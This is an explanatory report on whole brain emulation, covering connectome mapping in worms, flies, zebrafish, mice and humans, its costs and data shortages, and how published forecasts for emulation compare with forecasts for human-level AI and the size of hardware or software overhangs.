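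Emulating a brain without modelling its finest levels of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect larger ones only through some simple summary. Computers have this property, so someone emulating an old games console can ignore the currents in its transistors and keep track of ones and zeros. Turbulent fluids don't have it, since tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If the brain is like a turbulent fluid at every practical scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Experiments show that stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it sensed, but this doesn't show that emulation is infeasible, because a neuron may be a big enough unit to model.

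### Why wiring alone does not fix behaviour

When a neuron fires depends on the strengths of its connections as well as on which neurons connect to it. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which fires when its total input reaches 1. If each connection has a strength of 0.6, C fires only when A and B are active together. If each has a strength of 1.2, either one is enough. If A's connection has a strength of 1.2 and B's is −0.6, C fires only when A is active without B. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. Electron microscopy gives clues to these strengths, such as the number and size of synapses, but doesn't measure them.

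C's response also depends on timing. If its τ is 10 milliseconds, an input loses nearly two-thirds of its effect within 10 milliseconds. If τ is 50 milliseconds, C can combine signals that arrive much further apart. Neurons also influence one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. Randi and colleagues tested signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in worms by activating cells with light. The signals often didn't flow as the anatomy predicted, partly because of these chemicals.

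Learning is harder to model than signalling. A researcher can test a neuron's response to a picture a hundred times in an hour. But learning changes synapses over hours and days, so a modeller needs rules for how each synapse changes and long recordings to test those rules. In every organism that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. A wiring map can't replace long recordings, because it shows the brain at one moment, and nobody can map the same brain before and after training. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, which makes it hard to tell what the training changed.

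Small errors also accumulate. If a model strengthened a synapse by an extra 1 per cent each day and nothing corrected the drift, the synapse would be nearly 38 times its correct strength after a year. Real brains have processes that keep synapses in balance, so the model would need those too.

Learning might also require more detail than the workshop expected. Larval zebrafish gradually stop fleeing from a harmless stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this learning requires their cells to make new proteins. The roadmap includes protein concentrations only at level 7. A simple rule might capture the proteins' effect on synapses without representing the proteins themselves, but researchers would have to find that rule and test it.

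### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986 researchers published its connectome, the first for any animal. They had spent 15 years assembling it from parts of five worms, working partly with coloured pens on printed images. Critics of brain emulation often ask why, decades later, nobody has produced a convincing emulation of the worm.

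Schons answers that the missing data are recordings of the worm's neurons. The best ones cover about half of the neurons, and only for minutes. Recording is hard because a crawling worm's head can swing by nearly twice its own width in a second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The lack of recordings explains much of the delay, but it also means that even a complete connectome of a tiny nervous system wasn't enough to emulate it.

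The volunteer-supported OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, had to estimate many electrical properties from those of other species, because experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body and not back. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals pass both ways. Its simulated worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, using detailed models of 136 neurons. The team checked five of these models against electrical recordings from real cells, then assigned values to the others by type. It also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something new would be.

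Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best network could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. However well such a network predicts, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal steps don't correspond to the worm's.

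### The fruit fly

Researchers have mapped the complete connectome of the adult fruit fly, which has rich behaviour, including courtship songs. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of the fly brain based on the wiring of its about 140,000 neurons. They sent artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let activity spread through the network. Each neuron's response depended on its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether those connections excited or inhibited it. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming.

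This is some of the best evidence that wiring contains a good deal of information about function, since the modellers had no recording of every neuron. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. As Schons notes, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model can't fly, sing or learn.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a fly brain model connected to a simulated body, and its claims drew independent criticism. A body makes a brain model easier to test, but it can also make the model look better than it is. If the software that controls the legs already contains a walking pattern, the brain model only needs to switch it on, and the fly will walk convincingly however crude its brain is. Scrambling the brain model's wiring would be a useful check, because any behaviour that survives owes little to the connectome.

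### The zebrafish

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film most of its brain at once. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google Research recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, taking roughly one picture a second as the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The combined dataset has cost over $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Modellers will then be able to test how well an animal's wiring predicts its own neural activity across nearly a whole vertebrate brain.

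In a smaller but encouraging study, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in part of one fish's brainstem, including a circuit that holds the eyes steady. They then built a model of the circuit, basing the strength of each connection on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position was distributed among the neurons of 20 other fish. However, scientists had studied this circuit for years, and the team used existing knowledge of its parts to constrain the model.

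Another zebrafish model shows that a simulation can reproduce some of an animal's behaviour without emulating its brain. Liu and colleagues built simZFish without individual spikes or a full wiring map. Each of its units stands for the average activity of many neurons. The simulated fish can still hold its position in moving water by sight alone, and so can a robot that the team built to run the model.

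### Mice and people

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The dataset takes up 1.6 petabytes, according to the Allen Institute, one of the project's partners. The US National Institutes of Health are funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

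The mapping of human brain tissue has barely begun. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in it and, as of a 2025 report, had fully proofread the reconstructions of 104.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. They used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips also used to train AI models. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity would have taken ten hours. The chips spent much of the run waiting for signals from one another, because each simulated neuron has to communicate with neurons on other chips.

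The simulation had the right number of neurons but not the right wiring. The team extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. Each simulated neuron had an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The simulation was a fairly impressive test of the computer, but it didn't copy the author's brain. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's 1-to-1 sense has to include the connections of a particular brain.

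### What a connectome costs

The cost of mapping brains has fallen sharply. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in all. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. But Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

The cost of mapping a brain fell from $16,500 to $100 per neuron over nearly forty years, a 165-fold drop. At the current small-animal price of $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping one for $1 billion would require the price to fall to about $0.01 per neuron, a further 10,000-fold drop.

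The new tools might break with the old trend. If software takes over nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, and a simple extrapolation gives about $100 billion for the first human one. That is a little over $1 per neuron, more than a hundred times what a $1 billion project could spend. The estimate assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, so cheaper equipment would lower it. It also covers only the wiring. Data that combine wiring with recordings from the same individual cost considerably more, and nobody knows how to collect them for a whole human brain.

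### From levels of detail to a shortage of data

The 2008 roadmap proposed to forecast emulation level by level, working out the scanning resolution, storage and computing each level required, then estimating when these would be affordable. This approach assumes engineers can copy a brain once their instruments and computers are good enough.

By 2025 computing had become a smaller obstacle to brain emulation. A single chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no good model of the worm. Memory and communication between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues find that the more basic limitation is a lack of the measurements modellers need to set the numbers in their equations.

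The two accounts are compatible, and the second explains why the question of levels is still open. To learn whether protein concentrations matter, for example, researchers would build one model with them and one without, then see which better predicts how an animal behaves and learns. They would need wiring data, recordings and molecular data from the same animals, and such datasets are exceptionally rare. Seventeen years after the roadmap, experts still disagreed about whether an emulation must include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or individual molecules.

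Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting all of these data in worms, flies and fish first. Modellers could use them to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, then apply that knowledge to larger brains, which can be scanned but not fully recorded. Scanning is possible because dead tissue doesn't move and can be imaged over years. The plan depends on whether the rules learned in small animals also hold in the mammalian brain, and Schons calls this approach speculative. If the rules don't hold, modellers still wouldn't know the settings of billions of neurons, even with a perfect human connectome.

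The shortage of data also affects what kind of emulation would come first. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a generic emulation, which behaves and learns like a typical member of the species, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular brain's memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will probably combine data from many individuals. That would complicate Hanson's story, which begins with a lawyer who already knows contract law. A generic emulation would have to learn law first, using the processes that current models handle worst.

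### Digital twins

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a plan for what reporters called a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford won't say how much. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported on 11 November that the researchers were still waiting for ethics board approval to recruit participants.

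Participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe them, while the team records their brain activity with two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre, and a wearable helmet that detects magnetic fields times it to the millisecond, but neither scanner does both well. The team will train a large artificial neural network on recordings from both, then test it on data not used in training.

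By the definitions in the 2025 report, this isn't whole brain emulation. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a model that predicts brain activity, and its plan includes no map of individual neurons and synapses. The institute proposes that a model made to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will go beyond the scans and show brain activity in as much detail as implanted electrodes could. But the sample of human cortex described above had about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and many different patterns of activity among them would look the same on a scan. The extra constraints may rule out some of these patterns, but nobody has shown that they leave only the right one.

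Other projects use the name even more loosely. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains. Each model has 90 connected regions, adjusted to match an MRI scan. Models fitted to individuals matched their recorded brain activity an average of 12 per cent better than models of a group did. The models could help doctors study dementia, but they are around levels 2 and 3 on the roadmap's scale.

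Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick define a digital twin more strictly in a review summarised by The Brighter Side of News in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They say a twin must represent one living person and keep changing as new measurements arrive. Even a perfect emulation made from a dead brain would not qualify, because there would be no living person to measure. They judge a twin by how completely scientists can measure the person, and they conclude, as the 2025 report does, that measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing power.

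Predictive models may still advance faster than emulations, because researchers can train them on data they already know how to collect. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams, including Meta and Neuralink, released or began such models that year, and that neuroscientists are divided over whether good predictions will explain how the brain works. One test is whether a model can predict the effects of intervening in the brain. Daniel Yamins, a member of the Stanford project, wants a model that can tell doctors where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. To do this well, a model would probably have to capture some of the brain's causes and effects rather than only reproduce familiar patterns.

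## When each route is expected, and which comes first

Researchers still can't emulate a worm's brain, while AI companies already use AI to write much of their own code. This suggests that AI built from scratch will arrive before human brain emulation, though the published forecasts overlap. Forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to about 2050, or later under the strictest definitions, while those for human brain emulation range from the late 2040s into the next century.

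### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that emulation needs affordable computing power, a scanner that can handle a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each with these draws:

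- a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology (about level 5 of the 2008 roadmap's eleven) with a spread of about one level, which determines how much computing the emulation needs
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely
- an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of past data on computing prices, which gives the year when the budget buys enough computing
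- a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins, followed by about ten years of work, with a standard deviation of ten
- a period of neuroscience research that starts in the same year and varies much more, with a standard deviation of thirty years

The first whole brain emulation arrives when computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If a working scanner exists in 2044, enough computing power in 2051 and the necessary neuroscience in 2055, the first emulation runs in 2055, and neuroscience is the bottleneck.

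The median date for emulation was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. These figures exclude the 20 per cent of scenarios in which computing never became cheap enough. If those count as failures, the chance of emulation reaches 50 per cent around 2070.

The model's median date depends heavily on the curve used for computing prices. An older set of price data moved it to 2059, and a pure exponential, which follows the long-term trend and ignores the faster progress after 2000, moved it to 2115. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses.

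Two of those guesses now look doubtful, and they err in opposite directions. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of his scenarios, but by 2025 researchers considered missing measurements a more basic obstacle. If computing arrives early, the date depends mainly on the neuroscience, which Sandberg called the hardest part to estimate. He also assumed that serious scanning work would begin between 2014 and 2044, which gives an average start of 2029 if all those years are equally likely. Nobody had begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain by 2026, and ruling out the years already past moves the average to 2035.

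### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have made one. These are the median answers:

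| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human brain emulation are approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts are less likely to have been overrepresented.

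Most respondents thought emulation was possible, and only about one in ten gave a human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. Respondents were less sure what it would require. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories if researchers had recordings only from other animals of the species. The median estimate rose to 62 per cent if they had recordings from the same animal.

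### Schons's estimate

Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human emulation extends to the late 2090s, which is still before the survey's median.

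The forecasts differ partly because Schons was predicting the emulation of a generic human brain, while the survey respondents were predicting a copy of one particular brain. His estimate is also better informed, since he had studied the whole process for a year and the respondents spent about twenty minutes on the survey. But people who work on a technology full time are often too optimistic about it.

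### The earliest AI forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate does not account for slower growth in computing and staff.

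One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

The original method extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed multiplier, because a multiplier of 1 means AI gives no help, and track how quickly the remainder doubles.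 For example, if AI doubles an engineer's speed today and the remainder doubles every six months, the engineer will work at 3 times normal speed in six months, 5 times in a year and 9 times in eighteen months.

Forecast timelines became much shorter in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that using AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

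This forecast relies heavily on one company's uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If the same share of that were due to AI, AI's speed-up would be only about 1.2 times.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. From data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, though, so progress there could have accelerated even if his figures for the other companies are right.

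The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shorter forecasts are moving in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why the AI dates differ by decades

Other forecasters give later dates, largely because they are predicting different events. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second, stricter question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so it includes robotics.

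The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, was 2047.

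AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. In the previous year's survey, the date for every task was 2060. Such large changes suggest that many respondents have no firm estimate.

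Forecasters also use different methods. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will speed up AI research, so the later milestones will come closer together. Someone who extrapolates the past rate of progress, or expects many separate obstacles in law, medicine and management, will give a much later date. Surveys also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

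| Forecast | Method | What counts as success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Random scenarios | One human emulation at normal speed | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Survey of neuroscientists | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original brain's | 2125 |
| Schons | Study of the technology, expert interviews | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Lifland and colleagues | Model of AI progress, METR's estimates | AI that outdoes the best human researchers | 2027 |
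| Metaculus | Combined public forecasts | Broad tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | AI better than top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Survey of AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |

### How earlier predictions turned out

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine had come close to surpassing people at everything. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come in 2021. That year's language models could write fluent paragraphs, but they couldn't take over AI research.

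Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive in the first 21 years of that period, but it will arrive by 2030 if the AI Futures Project is right.

Good and Yudkowsky both predicted dates that were too early, which is a reason to distrust other early dates. However, they were predicting decades ahead, while the 2027 forecast is for about a year ahead and is based on measurements of AI that already does research work. It could still be wrong, but it can be checked sooner.

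### How firm the order is

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, claims that the expected dates for human-level AI and emulation have essentially no overlap. This is true for anyone who expects AI within ten years, but too strong for people who expect it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, because half of the 80 per cent probability falls before that year. If emulation ever succeeds, Sandberg's model gives it a one in four chance of doing so by 2053. If the two dates were independent, there would be about a 15 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.6) that in the early 2050s emulation would exist but human-level AI wouldn't.

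The true chance that emulation comes first is probably lower, because the dates are not independent. If AI progresses slowly, brain researchers will also have weaker software for tracing neurons and designing experiments. Using the neuroscientists' dates instead of Sandberg's reduces the chance to almost nothing. Someone who thinks emulation will probably come first has to expect AI to arrive very late, as Hanson did when he put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150.

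### How AI would change the date of emulation

Most emulation forecasts don't state how much help from AI they assume. The LessWrong memo considers how long emulation would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and soon led to something better. Advanced AI could take over most of the intellectual work. By the memo's figures, people would need 300 billion hours to correct the traced neurons of a human brain, but good enough AI could do nearly all of this work. It could also choose better experiments and write faster simulations.

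Other steps depend on chemistry and living cells:

| Step | What AI could shorten | What stays physical | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | Choice of experiments, simulations | Growing neurons, 1–3 months per batch | 3–12 months |
| Test the method on a mouse | Tracing neurons, finding mistakes | Scanning the brain, observing behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | Tracing neurons | Fixing, slicing, expanding, staining and imaging tissue | 2–4 months |

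The first step is the most uncertain, because nobody yet knows the rules by which connections change over hours and days. To learn them, researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and measure which molecules had changed. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

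Researchers could simulate the molecules instead. With current methods, this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but AI could improve the simulation software, whereas it can't make neurons mature much faster. According to the memo, even with good simulations, researchers will probably need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

Small errors in an emulation's rules could change the person, since a lack of sleep, a common antidepressant or a difference in one gene can alter how people learn or feel. The emulation might talk sensibly but gradually come to resemble someone on long-term medication. The memo therefore includes a mouse test before anyone destroys a human brain to scan it.

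The steps must mostly happen in sequence, because the mouse test needs the rules and the human scan needs a successful mouse. The shortest times add up to seven months and the longest to twenty. The memo puts the total at about six months "at the very optimistic end", which requires some overlap between steps, and says it could easily take over a year. Its summary gives a more cautious estimate of several years.

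A fast scan also requires a lot of equipment. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with components costing $1–2 billion. Finishing in two months would take about 96,000. These microscopes don't exist yet, so manufacturers would have to build them while researchers worked on the rules. According to the memo, even superintelligent AI probably wouldn't find a fundamentally better method, because any method has to extract an enormous amount of detail from deep inside the brain. This reasoning is strongest for the scanners known today. The memo mentions Kurzweil's nanobots only in passing and doesn't rule them out.

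### Reasons to expect a longer delay

Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process this much. Brain emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and a gain in one step doesn't multiply the gains in the others. Much of the skill is practical knowledge that people learn over years in the laboratory. Equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. Researchers might also discover that scanners must record more, for example if an accurate model of a neuron requires hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

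Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is about 22 years from 2026. For advanced AI to finish the job in one year, as the memo forecasts, about 95 per cent of that time would have to be time that AI and money could remove, such as waiting for funding, training staff, analysing data and redesigning experiments. That is possible in such a small field. It is harder to believe if most of the time would go into failed attempts. If researchers needed ten rounds of mouse tests at three months each, the tests alone would take two and a half years.

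Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects a longer delay. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the account of Kurzweil's forecasts with the same title) predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles probably put it beyond even that period. This is a judgement, with no breakdown of the steps, but his caution is notable because the rest of the essay is very optimistic about what AI can do for biology.

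The memo's estimate of about a year's delay is best read as a lower limit, because it starts when AI can already do nearly all of the intellectual work and assumes that somebody will immediately spend around $10 billion on the project. A human-level AI that was still improving might need several years to complete the same steps.

### How emulation research would change the date of AI

Partial knowledge of the brain from emulation research could also help people build AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that, for this reason, a project that solved between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would do more harm than good.

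The LessWrong memo estimates that the effect is tiny. It attributes about 3 per cent of AI progress to neuroscience and assumes that an extra $100 million for emulation would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21 per cent, or less than a day for every year until human-level AI. With the memo's highest figures, the gain is about four days.

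An average like this can hide a small chance of a large effect. If AI research were stuck for lack of an idea about how the brain learns, one discovery could make AI arrive years sooner. But recent AI has advanced with very little help from brain scanning, so the evidence so far supports the low estimate.

### What would reverse the order

Emulation would come first only if AI took much longer than current forecasts suggest, emulation arrived much sooner, or both. If AI companies still can't do without human researchers at the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong and the dates around 2050 will look more plausible. Data like Naam's could provide an earlier sign, if they showed AI still failing at long, untidy research tasks while its benchmark scores rose.

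For emulation, the most informative result would be a fly or fish model that learns as the real animal does and correctly predicts the behaviour of animals it was not fitted to. Schons's estimate implies a good fly emulation between 2029 and 2034. If it arrived around 2029 and the same methods soon worked in a mouse, an estimate of the late 2040s for a human brain would begin to look pessimistic. Emulation probably receives tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. According to the memo, spending on that scale would bring emulation forward considerably.

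A long pause in AI development could reverse the order without any breakthrough in brain research. If AI stopped improving in 2027, the pause would have to last about twenty years for emulation to arrive on Schons's optimistic schedule. It could be shorter if researchers were still allowed to use existing AI to trace neurons and design experiments. But AI might already be human-level by some of the definitions above when the pause began, in which case emulation would be first only in leading to superintelligence.

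## How sudden and how costly each change would be

How quickly the world would change after the first emulation depends largely on what researchers were still missing just before they succeeded, so we can't predict it from the date alone. The first copy might be slow and so expensive that it took years to become useful, or thousands of cheap, fast workers might follow it within days.

### The ingredient that comes last

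Emulation needs powerful computers, detailed scans and good models of brain cells. Suppose the scans and models are ready in 2040, but a computer that can run one emulation costs $1 billion. If the price halves every sixteen months, it takes just over thirteen years to fall to $1 million. During those years, everyone can see the change coming, and a few very expensive emulations find specialised uses. If the cell models are instead not ready until 2053, the same $1 billion buys a thousand emulations on the first day, or fewer that run faster.

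A hardware overhang exists when the computing power is available before the software, so the change can happen all at once when the software arrives. In a software overhang, the scans and models are ready before the computers needed to run them, so the change happens only as fast as computers improve.

Hanson made this point on his blog in 2009, after a team at IBM announced a simulation it compared in size to a cat's cortex. He considered this a bad kind of progress, because having the computing power ready early makes it more likely that the final step will be a sudden insight. One reader thought this conflicted with Hanson's position in his debate with Yudkowsky, where he had doubted that a small group could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that there are several kinds and degrees of local advantage, and that power could still be widely spread even if most future minds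 were copies of one person.

Sandberg measured the overhang in his random scenarios by counting how many emulations $1 million would buy when the first one arrived. He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

| Last to arrive | Share of scenarios | How the change might look | Emulations per $1 million at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
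| Computing power | 56% | Animal emulations work years earlier, and the human one waits for cheaper computers | 0.001 to 1 |
| Scanning | 8% | A few scanned people supply most of the copies | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Neuroscience | 35% | A breakthrough comes in a field that seemed stuck | Often under 1,000, sometimes billions |

The largest numbers of emulations come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling computing prices. Some reach 10¹⁶ emulations per $1 million, and Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take them. How often neuroscience or computing power comes last also depends heavily on the price data and the price curve used. With older price data, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of scenarios and computing power in only 32 per cent. With a pure exponential curve for computing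 prices, computing power usually came last and the overhangs were mild.

### How much warning there would be

An insight can produce a very large jump. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives the example of Nimbus, a cipher whose designer believed breaking it would take as much work as trying all 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Less than a year after its publication, someone found an attack that took about 2¹⁰ (roughly a thousand) steps.

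A cipher, however, is a small puzzle with one secret, and solving it takes only a computer. Emulation would probably give more warning, even if neuroscience were the last requirement met, because governments and investors would know what was coming once a test in mice succeeded. Researchers would still have to scan a person, which takes time unless someone has already done it. The change would therefore be most abrupt if a detailed human scan were already stored, computers were cheap, and the missing rule about how cells behave worked in people almost as soon as it worked in mice.

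Scanning is easier to track, because a project to scan a whole human brain would be hard to hide and its pace easy to calculate. If scanning were the last part of brain emulation to be developed, people could have years of warning and still face a sudden change, since the finished scan would run on cheap hardware in as many copies as anyone would pay for.

### The same argument for AI

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a common argument that cheap computers will soon match the brain's processing power, that software for human-level AI will follow within two decades, and that such AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can build a fast computer without knowing how to program intelligence.

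Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that people who are this pessimistic about AI software should expect the change to come late and very sharply. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many more copies until they get more chips, so the intelligence explosion will at first grow only about as fast as hardware does. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough for human-level AI. When somebody finds the right program, there will be enough computing power to run many copies, or a much faster or larger version.

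The summary gives some evidence for the pessimistic view. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Adding researchers may not help much if each discovery depends on the one before it. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten.

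Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity, but there is at least one way to do it. If chips stopped improving in 2035 and the software arrived in 2080, the overhang would be limited by the hardware of 2035. An extremely inefficient first program might need most of that hardware to run one copy.

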